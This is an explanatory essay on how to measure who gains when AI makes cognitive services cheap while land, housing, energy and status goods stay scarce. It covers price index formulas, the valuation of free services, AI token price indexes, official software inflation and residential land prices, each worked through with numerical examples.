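# Measuring who gains when AI makes some goods nearly free while others stay scarce

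## What it means to gain when some prices collapse and others do not

Artificial intelligence (AI) is driving down the price of cognitive services such as writing, advice, tutoring, analysis and programming. Land and energy are not getting cheaper in the same way, because AI does not quickly add to their supply. Neither are status goods, which people value partly because others have less of them. Economists have long studied how uneven price changes affect living standards, using price indexes, estimates of the value of free goods, and surveys of income and wealth. But the effect differs from one household to the next, and average price indexes and gross domestic product (GDP) do not show these differences.

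Suppose two households each spend $1,000 a month, and the price of cognitive services then falls by three quarters while rents rise by a tenth. A freelance designer spends $200 on tutoring for her children, an accountant and some software, and $800 on rent. The same purchases now cost her $930, which leaves her $70 better off. A retired couple spend $40 on cognitive services and $960 on rent. The same purchases now cost them $1,066, so they are $66 short. They could reduce the loss by using more of the cheaper services, but these can't replace housing.

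### Buyer, user, earner, owner

So far the designer wins and the couple lose, and both verdicts could be wrong, because households do more than shop. As a buyer, a household pays the new prices. As a user of free services, it may get an AI assistant's help for nothing, a benefit that leaves no trace in its spending. As an earner, it sells work whose price AI may change. As an owner, it may hold land, housing or shares whose returns move too. With invented but not far-fetched figures, the full account might look like this:

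| Monthly effect | Designer | Retired couple |
|---|---|---|
| As buyer | +$70 | −$66 |
| As user of free services | +$30 | +$10 |
| As earner | −$150 | $0 |
| As owner | $0 | +$90 |
| Net gain | −$50 | +$34 |

The designer loses $150 in fees because clients now get part of her work from AI. The couple moved to be near their grandchildren and let out their old house for $900, and that rent has also gone up by a tenth. If they had stayed in the house, they would have been their own landlord and tenant, so the higher rent would have cost them nothing and brought them no cash.

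AI can raise or lower workers' pay. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) sets out a model in which the price of AI equals its unit cost, and the wages of the workers it can replace are tied to that price. As AI becomes more productive, its price drops and so does those workers' pay, even if the AI industry employs few people. But most jobs combine several tasks that depend on one another. The Stanford economist Charles Jones therefore argues, in the slides of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), that automating three quarters of a job's tasks can raise the pay for the rest. The example is radiologists, who are more numerous and better paid than a decade ago. Pay falls when AI takes over every task in a job, as Jones expects it to do with Uber drivers.

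*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* traces part of the gains to the owners of scarce inputs that AI production needs, such as energy, land and computing infrastructure. An ordinary household's share of these gains depends on what it owns, and many households own very little.

Adding the table's four lines makes sense only if they all measure the same thing, so each must be defined carefully. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that income, output and consumer surplus are not interchangeable. In the table, for example, the designer cannot use the $30 of free services to pay her landlord.

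### Real income and the price index

A spending share is the fraction of a household's spending that goes to one good. A price index is an average of price changes, weighted by spending shares. Dividing money income by the index gives real income, the amount the money can buy. A price index is meant to track the cost of reaching a given level of well-being (Jaravel 2020, *Inflation Inequality*), but computing that cost exactly would require a full model of people's tastes. For 50,000 products, about the minimum that statistical agencies observe, a flexible model would need some 1.25 billion parameters, so agencies use simpler formulas.

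Write p for a price and q for a quantity, with 0 for the old period and 1 for the new, and let Σ stand for the sum over all goods. Then:

Laspeyres index = Σ p₁q₀ ÷ Σ p₀q₀

Paasche index = Σ p₁q₁ ÷ Σ p₀q₁

Fisher index = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

The Laspeyres index compares the cost of the old basket at new and old prices, and the Paasche index does the same for the new basket. The IMF (International Monetary Fund) argues that the two baskets are equally representative, so it may make sense to take a symmetric average of the two results. The Fisher index is one such average, their geometric mean.

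The designer's household shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose that she reacts to cheap advice by using much more of it, and keeps the same flat:

| | Old price | New price | Old quantity | New quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice (hours) | $20 | $5 | 10 | 24 |
| Housing (square metres) | $20 | $22 | 40 | 40 |

She spends $1,000 in both periods. The old basket costs $930 at the new prices, so the Laspeyres index is 0.93. Her old spending shares give the same result. She spent 20% of her money on something whose price fell to a quarter of its old level and 80% on something whose price rose by a tenth, and 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.93. The new basket costs $1,000 now but would have cost $1,280 before, so the Paasche index is about 0.78. The Fisher index is about 0.85.

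Her money income is unchanged, so her real income has risen by 7.5%, 28% or 17%, depending on the formula. Jaravel notes that Laspeyres tends to overstate inflation, because it ignores people switching to goods that have become cheaper, and that Paasche tends to understate it. The choice of formula hardly matters when prices move by a few percent a year, but it can matter more than most of the data when a price falls by three quarters.

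The weights matter as well. In a research note that Fortune (2026) reported in May, the Goldman Sachs economist Manuel Abecasis estimated how much AI-related price pressures had added to US inflation over the past year. Abecasis put it at about 0.3 percentage points on one official measure, core PCE, and 0.1 points on another, core CPI. Those two measures cover somewhat different spending and weight it differently. Rich and poor households also buy different things, which is why a statistician who wants to know who gains needs group price indices, each built on the spending of one income group. (The estimate is a reminder, too, that AI's first measurable effect on consumer prices has been to push some of them up.)

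### Putting a money value on being better off

An index based on spending gives no weight to a service that costs nothing. To value free services, economists ask how much people would pay for them or how much money they would accept to give them up.

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give for a good. Suppose the designer would pay up to $60 for an hour with a tax adviser. Her consumer surplus is that amount minus the price, so it is $40 if the adviser charges $20, $55 if the price drops to $5, and the full $60 if the hour becomes free. When the hour is free, her recorded spending on tax advice falls to zero, even though her benefit from it is greatest.

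Willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which she would give up a good she already has. She might want $90 to do without a free AI tax helper for that hour, although she would have paid only $60 to get it. Her budget limits what she can pay but not what she can ask for. The gap between the two measures may be wide for someone with very little money, so choosing between them is partly a choice about how much poor people's benefits count.

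Economists have run online choice experiments that offer people money to give up a service. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* considers this work a major advance in measurement, but objects that the answers depend on preferences that people may have adapted to their circumstances or that others may have manipulated. The objection has some force for a product that people consult every day and that companies design to keep them coming back.

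Equivalent variation measures the gain as the sum of money that, at the old prices, would have made the household exactly as well off as the change did. For the designer's purchases it cannot be more than $280, because with $1,280 at the old prices she could have bought the same basket she chose at the new ones. The Fisher index puts the figure at about $173, assuming that her spending shares depend only on prices and not on how rich she is.

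Equivalent variation also works where there is no price to compare. For a free service it equals WTA, because the money that would compensate someone for never having had the service is what they would accept to give it up. A rise in rent, a fall in fees and a free assistant can therefore all be measured in dollars at the old prices and listed in one column. The designer's $70 in the first table is a conservative estimate by this standard, since it leaves out what she gains by using more advice than before.

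### Baumol's mechanism

In the example, housing rose from 80% of the designer's spending to 88%, although she rented no more space. The economist William Baumol described the general pattern in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967).

Baumol divided the economy into two sectors. In the progressive sector, output per hour of work grows at a rate r. In the stagnant sector it stays constant, because the labour is itself what people are buying. For example, a half-hour piece for five horn players takes two and a half hours of work. Workers can move between the sectors, so wages rise together. Higher productivity offsets the higher wages in the progressive sector, and the cost of a unit stays the same. Productivity doesn't rise in the stagnant sector, so the cost of a unit climbs without limit. The ratio of the stagnant sector's unit cost to the progressive sector's grows at the rate r,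 so at 2% a year it doubles about every 35 years.

A stagnant good can become relatively more expensive without taking a larger share of spending. If people cut back in exact proportion as its price rises, its share stays constant. Baumol expected some activities to shrink into luxuries or disappear. The share rises when people cannot easily cut back, or when they want more of the good as they grow richer. Baumol's examples included higher education, for which families kept paying ever larger fees.

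AI has changed which activities belong on Baumol's list of stagnant ones. Teaching was his clear-cut example, but tutoring is now among the services whose price is falling. Land is among the things that are not getting cheaper, and it is expensive because its supply is fixed, not because it takes a lot of labour. The arithmetic of spending shares is the same, though. Housing is hard to cut back on, so its share of spending tends to rise when its relative price does.

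Rising incomes shift spending in the same direction. Imas's *What will be scarce?* cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that income effects account for over 75% of the historical shift between sectors, and price effects for about a quarter. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, largely because people don't eat proportionally more as they grow richer. Economists call tastes non-homothetic when spending shares change with income. If AI raises some incomes and not others, the weights in different households' price indexes will diverge even if everyone faces the same prices.

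Once a good makes up a small share of a household's spending, further cuts in its price barely lower the cost of living, which comes to depend mostly on goods that do not get cheaper. If cognitive services make up 2% of a household's spending, a fall in their price to zero lowers its Laspeyres index by 2%. If rent takes 80% of the same budget, a 2.5% rent increase offsets that fall.

Jones makes a related point about the whole economy, which the managing editor of the journal that published his work describes in Conversable Economist (2026). A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but productivity has not risen comparably. Software is only about 2% of the US economy, so even unlimited free software would boost the economy without transforming it. Jones and Tonetti (2026) formalize the argument in *Past Automation and Future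 A.I*. When tasks cannot easily substitute for one another, total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited, because the scarcest tasks limit the total.

A sector can provide large benefits even when its share of spending is small. Coey (2025) points out that a sector's share can fall because its output has become so abundant that the price has plummeted. Spending shares measure what people pay rather than what they get, and for free services the two are unrelated.

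### Who keeps the gains?

People have argued over who gains from new technology since the first factories. Krugman (2026) recalls in *Technology, Capital and Skills* that the economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that workers had little to fear from machinery, but had changed his mind by 1821. According to Fair Observer, the American writer Henry George asked in 1879 why poverty persisted amid railways and telegraphs, and answered that landowners were capturing the gains as rent.

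Today's optimists expect cheap and free services to spread the gains widely. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell, who is no optimist about inequality, illustrates how this could happen. A few people own all the oases in a desert and live well by selling water. Each can earn more by digging another well, so they all dig until the desert is a swamp. They now have far more water to sell, but its price has fallen by proportionally more, so their combined income is lower than before, while everyone who drinks the water is better off. Fair Observer applies similar reasoning to knowledge, comparing professionals who charged for access to it to toll booth operators and arguing that AI takes away what they charged for. If this is right, the largest gains will be in consumer surplus, which income statistics mostly won't measure.

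The opposing view is that the gains go to the owners of whatever stays scarce. George's followers would look for those gains in land. Trammell would look in companies, because natural resources earn only around 5% of world income and an ordinary house near Kansas City is of little use to an automated economy. He argues that once machines can do without human labour, robots will stay useful however many there are, and nearly all income will go to their owners. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stocks. Gains from owning homes, land and shares therefore have to be measured separately, since a household can own a lot of one and none of the others.

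The two expectations are less opposed than they look. Trammell's pessimism applies to full automation; while human labour remains a bottleneck, Trammell thinks workers' share of income could even rise. A falling labour share also does not prove that workers are losing. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that wages may well rise while labour's share falls, though it grants that wages could also fall to zero. *AI and the Economy* (2026) states more generally that the effect on welfare depends on both the size of the benefits and how they are distributed.

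One recent result turns part of the dispute into something a statistician could check. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a third good that stands for all other resources. Total rent on the fixed good then obeys an exact rule:

rent = (β ÷ γ) × (M − qX)

Here M is the economy's stock of other resources and qX is total spending on the automated good, its price times its quantity. The weights β and γ measure how much people care about the fixed good and the third good, respectively. Suppose the weights are equal and M is 100. If people spend 40 on the automated good, rent is 60. If its price collapses and spending on it drops to 20, rent rises to 80. But if people use so much more of it that spending rises to 50, rent falls to 50. Landowners therefore gain from a price collapse only if total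 spending on the cheap good falls, as the designer's spending did, from $200 to $120.

Song's rule is a theorem about a simplified economy with competitive markets and a single fixed good, and Song tests it only in simulations. It also leaves out digital services that everyone can use at once, the kind the optimists have in mind. Even so, it is a better guide to what to measure than either slogan.

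The natural first step is to measure price changes, both for AI services of a fixed quality and for land, energy and status goods, because nearly everything else depends on them. The second is to measure spending weights separately for each income group. Spending records leave out the value of free services, so the third step is to estimate that value separately. Income and ownership come next, measured for the same households if possible. In Song's model, a household's share of the scarce good depends on its purchasing power and assets together, and separate statistics on each cannot show whether the same people hold both. Warning signs of harmful concentration come last, because choosing them well requires knowing which of the four channels is changing, and for whom.

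## Measuring how far the price of AI services has fallen

To measure a price change, a statistician needs to compare the price of the same product at two dates. This is difficult with AI because companies replace their models with better ones every few months. Lighting posed the same problem over a much longer period. In a study published in 1996, the economist William Nordhaus solved it by tracking the price of a fixed amount of light, whatever kind of lamp produced it.

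### The price of light

Since 1800, people have switched from tallow candles to kerosene to light bulbs, and a statistician who follows the price of each in turn will miss the gain from each switch. Nordhaus therefore measured light in lumen-hours, the brightness of a source multiplied by the time it burns. A candle gives off 13 lumens, and a typical modern bulb gives off almost 100 times as much.

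*Why the falling cost of light matters*, a BBC article by Tim Harford, describes how Nordhaus estimated the price of light from technologies that left no price records. He burned 9 kg of wood beside a light meter, then did the same with sesame oil in a Roman lamp. This let him express the price of light in hours of work. Sixty hours of gathering and chopping wood yield 1,000 lumen-hours, as much as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. Sixty hours' pay bought ten days of bulb light in 1900, more than five months in 1920 and about 52 years in the early 1990s. Measured in labour, light became about 500,000 times cheaper between the wood fire and the early 1990s.

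The fall since 1800 is smaller in money terms. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996) report in their introduction to *The Economics of New Goods* that a unit of light in 1992 cost one three-hundredth of what it had in 1800. They credit Nordhaus's choice of unit for the result. Because he priced lumens, he could compare gaslight with electric light directly and count the gain from switching.

Nordhaus then made a broader estimate that is harder to believe. Official data showed US real wages rising 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. He guessed how far price indexes had missed quality improvements in other goods, and put the true rise at between 40-fold and 190-fold. The economist Charles Hulten calculated that, with average disposable income at about $17,200 in 1991, the higher figure leaves the average American of 1800 with $90 a year in 1991 money. Part of the problem is that each extra lamp is worth less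 than the one before, since the first lets people read after dark and the twentieth lights a cupboard. Likewise, even a correct price for one AI service is not enough to measure living standards.

### From tokens to a price index

AI suppliers usually charge businesses by the token, a fragment of a word. The price of a million tokens doesn't measure how good the answers are, just as the price of a candle doesn't measure how much light it gives. The nearest equivalent to the lumen, a unit of light output, is a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions.

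Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, collected prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach several hundred models. They matched the prices to a composite score covering eight benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and similar skills, and tracked the lowest price for each level of performance. The price of a model comparable to GPT-4, which was among the best available in 2023, fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years.

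Yet the average price that developers paid per token hardly changed during 2025. They paid about $1 per million tokens sent and between $2 and $4 per million received. They were switching to better models instead of paying less for the same ones. The median score of the models they used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 by the end of the year on a scale from 0 to 1.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, turned these prices into a single index. They start with the cheapest model in each performance tier and take its price for a million tokens of input. For each pair of neighbouring months they compute a Fisher index, the formula used for the designer's household above. Finally they multiply the monthly results together, which economists call chaining. An example with invented figures and two tiers shows how this works:

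| | January price | February price | January use (million tokens) | February use (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tier | $1.00 | $0.80 | 60 | 70 |
| Advanced tier | $10.00 | $7.00 | 4 | 6 |

January's purchases cost $100 at January prices and $76 at February prices, so the Laspeyres index is 0.76. February's purchases cost $98 at February prices and would have cost $130 at January prices, so the Paasche index is 0.754. The Fisher index is 0.757, a fall of about 24% in one month. After twelve such months, the price would be about 3.5% of its starting level.

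A new top tier joins the index only in the month after its launch. If a company launches a better model in March at $50 per million tokens, the model has no effect on the index until April, when its price may have moved. This stops an expensive new product from looking like inflation, but it also leaves out the benefit of being able to buy something new.

Korinek and McKelvey found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell at a trend rate of 97% a year, so the same money bought 35 times as many tokens after a year. But buyers want answers rather than tokens, and models' responses to benchmark questions became about 2.2 times as long each year. An answer therefore cost 2.2 ÷ 35, or about 6%, of its price a year earlier, which gives their final figure of a 94% fall a year. The correction applies one average growth rate to all models, so the price may have fallen much less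 for someone whose questions require long chains of reasoning.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, even as AI prices fell. They assume that about half of this went to developing models and the rest to running them. Because spending rose, Song's rule implies that falling AI prices had not pushed up land rents by 2025.

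Other researchers have priced different things and got different answers. *The Price of Progress (2025)* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that token prices fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study of the expected cost of getting a correct answer to a mathematics problem. That cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one benchmark, MATH 500, but only 3.23-fold on another, AIME 2024, which draws on a competition for strong school students. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, the figure for reaching a given capability is 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Converted into percentages, the estimates look like this:

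| Source of the estimate | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Tokens from a GPT-4-class model | About 97% |
| Korinek and McKelvey | Answers, averaged over tiers | 94% |
| Epoch AI, cited in *The Price of Progress* | Tokens at various performance levels | 90% to 99.9% |
| Study cited in *The Price of Progress* | Correct answers on MATH 500 | 96% |
| Study cited in *The Price of Progress* | Correct answers on AIME 2024 | 69% |
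| Epoch AI | Reaching a given capability | 80% to 90% |

All of these falls are very fast by the standards of price statistics, but the difference between 69% and 96% a year compounds quickly. After two years, a service costs about a tenth of its original price at the first rate and less than a five-hundredth at the second. Publishers of such an index should therefore give separate figures for different kinds of task.

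The fall in prices may not last, either. The OpenRouter prices run only to December 2025. Korinek and McKelvey expect the fall to slow, or even reverse, once AI can do so much of people's work that its price depends on what it would cost to employ people instead. Suppliers with market power would find it easier to charge that much.

### What a benchmark score is worth

The main weakness of these indexes is that two models with the same score may not be equally useful. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain, and there are reasons to think the error is systematic.

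Measured prices may overstate the real fall partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small, cheap model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle on other tasks. An index built on the cheapest model in each tier is especially likely to overstate the fall, because that model will often be distilled.

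Buyers' choices also suggest that test scores miss something. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores. Yet in December 2025 open models handled only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter. Closed models may be better in ways the tests don't capture, in which case the index exaggerates the price fall. Or buyers may avoid open models for reasons such as privacy, reputation and customer support, in which case the low price is real but many buyers don't take it.

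Leaving out new capabilities pushes the error in the other direction. Bresnahan and Gordon describe a study by the economist Shane Greenstein of computers between 1968 and 1981, which separated the falling price of computing power from the arrival of machines that could do larger jobs. These machines provided as much as half of buyers' consumer surplus in the 1970s. If AI is similar, 94% may be too high for tasks that earlier models could already do and still understate the gain to someone who needed a task those models could not do.

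Fixed tiers do have one clear advantage over dividing price by score, because the statistician has to assume only that models in the same tier are equally good. Demirer and colleagues point out that a rise from 20 to 21 on their composite index may not be worth as much as a rise from 60 to 61, yet dividing price by score treats the two as equal.

For a household, a better unit would be a finished piece of work, such as a correct tax return. Its price should include the time someone spends checking it, just as the full cost of light from an oil lamp included the time spent trimming the wick and cleaning the glass. A statistician could pay for the same twenty tax returns every year, have an accountant check them and record the total cost of each correct one. This would be slower and more expensive than downloading benchmark scores, but it would measure something much closer to what the designer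 in the example buys.

### The official software index

The official US price index for software rose sharply while the price of AI answers was falling fast. *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation*, a Federal Reserve note by Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), examines the software category in the PCE index, one of the two main measures of US consumer prices. Prices in the category had been falling by about 5% a year for 25 years, but between November 2025 and March 2026 they rose by about 20%, an annual rate of 73%. This added two thirds of a percentage point to core PCE inflation, which excludes food and energy and was running at an annual rate of 4.4%.

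Some of the increase came from flash drives rather than software. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the PCE index, takes its software prices from the consumer price index (CPI) of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the CPI category also covers flash drives and blank discs. AI data centres need so much storage that they have driven up the price of flash memory. Barbarino and colleagues checked the 20 best-selling flash drives on several shopping sites and found that their average price had risen by 69% since November.

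How much this mattered depends on weights that the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not publish. In its survey of household spending, portable memory makes up about 11% of the category. Barbarino and colleagues average flash drives equally with three kinds of blank disc, whose prices hardly moved, and find that memory prices rose 19.5%. Memory products would then account for only about 2 points of the category's 20-point increase. But few people still buy blank discs, and if the 11% is all flash drives, they account for nearly 8 points. Barbarino and colleagues also use a statistical model to estimate the weight, and get 30%. With that weight, flash drives alone could explain the entire increase.

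The remaining causes come from how statisticians track software prices. They use the matched-model method, following the price of an identical item from month to month and replacing it only when it disappears from sale. This used to capture some quality improvement indirectly, because shops discounted the old version of a program when a new one came out, and statisticians recorded the discount as a fall in price.

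This mechanism fails for subscriptions because the supplier keeps updating the product, leaving no old version to discount. Suppose the designer pays $20 a month for a drawing program. The supplier adds an AI assistant that is worth $15 a month to her and raises the fee to $24. She is $11 better off, but a statistician who treats the program as the same item records a 20% price increase. Heavier use can also look like inflation if subscribers send the assistant twice as many requests and the supplier raises the fee to cover the computing costs. The index then shows a higher price even though subscribers are paying for a larger quantity.

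The matched-model method would also work poorly for the AI models themselves. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models mostly keep their launch price for as long as they are sold, and that a new version often starts at the price of the old one. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, cost nearly the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Tracking each model separately would show almost no price change, even as buyers got much more for their money.

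The usual remedy is a hedonic index. The statistician uses regression to estimate how much each measurable characteristic, such as a computer's speed or memory, adds to the price, and then works out what a product of constant quality would cost. The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes no such adjustment for software. Bresnahan and Gordon illustrate the limits of hedonic methods with cars. Weight and horsepower are easy to measure, but drivers care more about how a car rides and handles. Bresnahan and Gordon add that a hedonic index works well when a new product is a near-perfect substitute for older ones, but misses part of the gain otherwise.

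Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes using benchmark scores, reliability data and user satisfaction to adjust software prices. Barbarino and colleagues try the first, and find an average improvement of 39.4% between November and March across 117 comparisons of successive versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Consumer software did not improve as much as the best AI models, so the adjusted price depends heavily on a guess about how much of the gain carried over. By their estimate, software prices, excluding the memory products, rose at an annual rate of 74%. If a quarter of the benchmark gain reached consumers, the rate drops to 31%. If half of it did, the same arithmetic gives less than 2%.

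Barbarino and colleagues conclude that between a quarter and well over half of the category's contribution to core PCE inflation may be measurement error. The lower figure is weakly supported because it comes from subtracting memory products without reassigning their weight to software, even though they estimate that software prices rose as fast as the category as a whole. The upper figure depends on the guess about quality.

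### How little the official indexes can move

Even a perfect correction might barely change the overall inflation figures. Software and accessories make up 1.2% of core PCE but only 0.035% of core CPI. The CPI weights come from a survey in which the average household reported spending $27.52 on software in 2024. The PCE weights come from what businesses say they sell to consumers, which may include programs that people buy for work. Households may also forget some of what they spend.

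Suppose every item in the category became 94% cheaper in a year, as AI answers did. With the smaller weight, the effect on core CPI would be:

0.035% × 0.94 = 0.033%

With the smaller weight, the fall would be about 0.03%, too small to show after rounding. With the larger weight, core PCE would fall by about 1.1%, enough to make headlines. Both figures use the weights from before the price fall, and a later section explains why that is risky when a price falls nearly to zero. They also count all software as AI, so they overstate the effect.

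Official price indexes have been late to include new goods before. The US CPI did not include cars until 1935. By then, according to a study that Bresnahan and Gordon summarize, the quality-adjusted price of cars had fallen by around 5% a year relative to other prices since 1906, with the fastest decline in the first decade.

Most AI users pay nothing, which keeps the weight of AI services in a price index low. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) report in *Making AI Count* that OpenAI had 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users. A lower subscription price would not change what users who don't subscribe spend.

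### Do households pay less for other things?

Households also pay for AI indirectly. An accountant who uses AI to prepare tax returns has lower costs and might charge less. Firms buy a large part of AI services for this kind of use, so their prices could matter more to household budgets than the price of a chatbot subscription. As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US real GDP growth in 2025 would have been 4 percentage points higher if the improvements in AI had passed fully into final goods and services, but they don't suggest that this happened.

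Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, looked for an effect on the prices that industries charge. Working at the BEA, they divided 61 private industries into those that used AI most, according to a Census survey, and the rest. They then compared price growth before 2022 with price growth in 2022 and 2023. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that without AI the two groups' price growth would have changed by the same amount. The averages in their data are enough to reproduce the main result:

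| Average yearly growth in output prices | Before 2022 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 other industries | 2.2% | 5.6% | +3.4 points |
| 11 AI-intensive industries | 1.2% | 2.3% | +1.1 points |

Price growth increased in both groups, but by 2.3 percentage points less in the AI-intensive group. Highfill and Samuels describe this as price growth about 2 points a year lower, and the difference is statistically significant. When they instead defined the group as the industries that used AI most in 2018, the estimate was 2.4 points.

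They say that their results do not establish cause and effect. Inflation in 2022 and 2023 was unusually high, and the two groups are very different kinds of business. Before 2022, materials made up about 25% of the value of output in the other industries and 5% in the AI-intensive ones. Anything that raised the prices of goods faster than those of services in those years would produce the same pattern. Using the 2018 definition does not remove this problem if it picks out similar industries.

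GPT-3.5 came out only in late 2022, so the "after" period mostly covers older kinds of AI and the first year of chatbots. The sample is also small, with two years and 11 industries, and each industry counts equally, whatever its size. The prices are what producers charge all customers, including other firms, not what households pay in shops.

If the effect is real, households may not gain the full amount. Labour costs added 1.1 percentage points a year less to price growth in the AI-intensive industries than the comparison with other industries would predict, which is about half the whole gap. This could reflect slower wage growth, less use of labour or both. A household that buys from these industries would benefit, but one that works in them, like that of the designer with falling fees, might lose more in pay than it saves from lower prices.

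In a June 2026 blog post, BEA director Vipin Arora announced that the bureau would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy that year (Arora 2026). Highfill and Samuels also want figures on how much each industry spends on AI, along with AI price indexes that hold quality constant. With those data, economists could compare firms in the same trade, such as accountants with large and small AI bills, to see whether the firms whose costs fell most also cut their fees.

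## Measuring the prices of land, energy and status goods

Land prices should be easier to track than the prices of AI services, because a plot of land stays the same from year to year. But most households never see the price of the land they live on, since owners paid for it years ago and tenants pay a single rent for land and building. The price of electricity appears on household bills, but economists disagree about how much of it to attribute to AI. Status goods are even harder to measure, because a household that buys one is partly buying higher status than its neighbours.

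### The rent that owners don't pay

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) treats a house as an investment and the shelter it provides as consumption. It therefore excludes house prices, mortgage interest and property taxes from the CPI and instead counts the rent that owners' homes would fetch, though nobody pays this rent. According to BLS's *Measuring Price Change in the CPI*, this owners' equivalent rent makes up 26.2% of the index, and the rent that tenants pay makes up 7.8%.

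Interviewers ask owners what their home would rent for, unfurnished and without utilities, to set the weight of the owners' index. BLS measures the price change entirely from rented homes, recording the rents of about five in each sampled neighbourhood every six months. Neighbourhoods with many owners count for more in the index, as do detached houses where owners are more likely than tenants to live in them. BLS then takes out the cost of utilities, adjusts for improvements to the building and its ageing, and converts the six-month change into a monthly one. If rents rise by 3% in six months, the monthly change is about 0.5% (the sixth root of 1.03, minus 1).

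Most of the sampled tenants pay the same rent as six months earlier, so if well-paid AI engineers move into a city and landlords start asking new tenants for 20% more, the index will reflect the increase only gradually.

Missing data can affect measured inflation as much as AI does. A government shutdown stopped BLS from collecting rents in October 2025, so BLS reused its April figures and recorded no change. Other methods that BLS later tried for filling the gap put annual inflation in owners' rent 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points higher until April 2026, when the error disappeared. Owners' rent has a 26% weight in the CPI, so the shutdown lowered overall CPI inflation by roughly 0.1 points. The Goldman Sachs estimate of AI's effect on core CPI was also 0.1 points.

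Even if a rent index were perfect, a rise in it would affect tenants and owners differently. Suppose the market rent of two identical flats, one rented and one owner-occupied, rises from $2,000 to $2,200 a month. The tenant has $200 less to spend on other things. The owner pays nothing more, yet a price index for owners records the same 10% increase in housing costs. Statisticians can correct for this by also adding $200 to the owner's income, as rent received from herself, so that the two entries cancel out. Without this correction, owners will look poorer wherever land is getting more expensive.

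### Separating the land from the house

AI could push the prices of land and buildings in opposite directions. Robots might make a house cheaper to build, but they cannot move its plot closer to the city centre. *The Price of Residential Land for Counties, ZIP Codes, and Census Tracts* (Davis, Larson and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways to separate land prices from building prices. The most direct uses sales of vacant plots, but these plots differ in ways that are hard to adjust for, such as whether they have water and sewer lines. Regression can in principle split the price of a house between land and building, but valuable buildings tend to stand on valuable land, so their effects are hard to tell apart. The paper uses the third method, which subtracts the cost of replacing the building in its present condition from the value of the whole property.

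Subtracting a building's replacement cost from the property's value underestimates the value of the land under old houses. In a model by Davis and colleagues, a new house is worth 100, of which the building accounts for 70 and the land for 30. After 80 years, the worn building would still cost 10.8 to replace, but it is fit only to be knocked down. The property is therefore worth only the 30 for its land, but subtracting 10.8 puts the land at 19.2. The error is small for buildings less than 20 years old. To be safe, Davis and colleagues used only homes that appraisers rated as equivalent to 15 years old or less. This and other checks left them with 6.7 million of their 21.4 million appraisals.

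The Federal Housing Finance Agency has since extended the data. Its *Land Price Appreciation During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) estimates that US residential land prices rose 8.0% a year between 2012 and 2022, fast enough to double in nine years. Land's share of home values rose from 37.0% to 39.9%. Nearly all of this happened before the first popular chatbots, so land prices could keep rising quickly for reasons unrelated to AI.

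The national figure is a poor guide to most places. FHFA sorted counties into 25 groups by their number of single-family homes. The group with the most homes, largely in California, has more land value than the other 24 combined. Since 2019, land prices have risen in 95% of counties, yet land's share of home values has stayed flat or fallen in 66% of them because building costs were rising too. Using house prices as a proxy for land prices would therefore attribute some of the rise in building costs to land.

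### Sellers gain and buyers lose

When land prices rise, owners become richer on paper. Whether they are better off depends on what they do next, as Fagereng, Gomez and colleagues, in *Asset-Price Redistribution*, show with a short formula:

welfare gain = Σ R⁻ᵗ × (net sales in year t) × (price deviation in year t)

Net sales are what a person sells minus what they buy, so they are negative for a buyer. The price deviation is how far the price is above the path it would otherwise have followed. R is one plus the interest rate and converts future sums into today's money.

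Suppose home prices end up 10% above their expected path while rents stay the same. The designer plans to buy a $300,000 flat in five years, which will now cost her an extra $30,000. At an interest rate of 3%, that is a loss of about $25,900 in today's money. The retired couple plan to sell their old house in the same year for the same price, so they gain about $25,900. Their neighbour, who will never move, gains nothing. Her house is worth more, but it provides the same shelter, and the price of an equivalent house has risen by the same amount.

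Fagereng and colleagues applied the formula to financial transactions across Norway between 1994 and 2019, a period in which house prices grew much faster than rents. The average gain was about $10,000 per person, but people at the 1st percentile lost $185,000 and those at the 99th gained $273,000. People who were 15 or younger at the end of 1993 lost about $13,000 on average, mainly because they had yet to buy homes, and cheaper mortgages only partly offset the higher prices. Those aged 30 or more gained about $22,000. The wealthiest 1% gained $73,000, and people near the bottom of the wealth distribution gained almost nothing. Wealth statistics would not have shown most of these differences, because nearly everyone's measured wealth rose.

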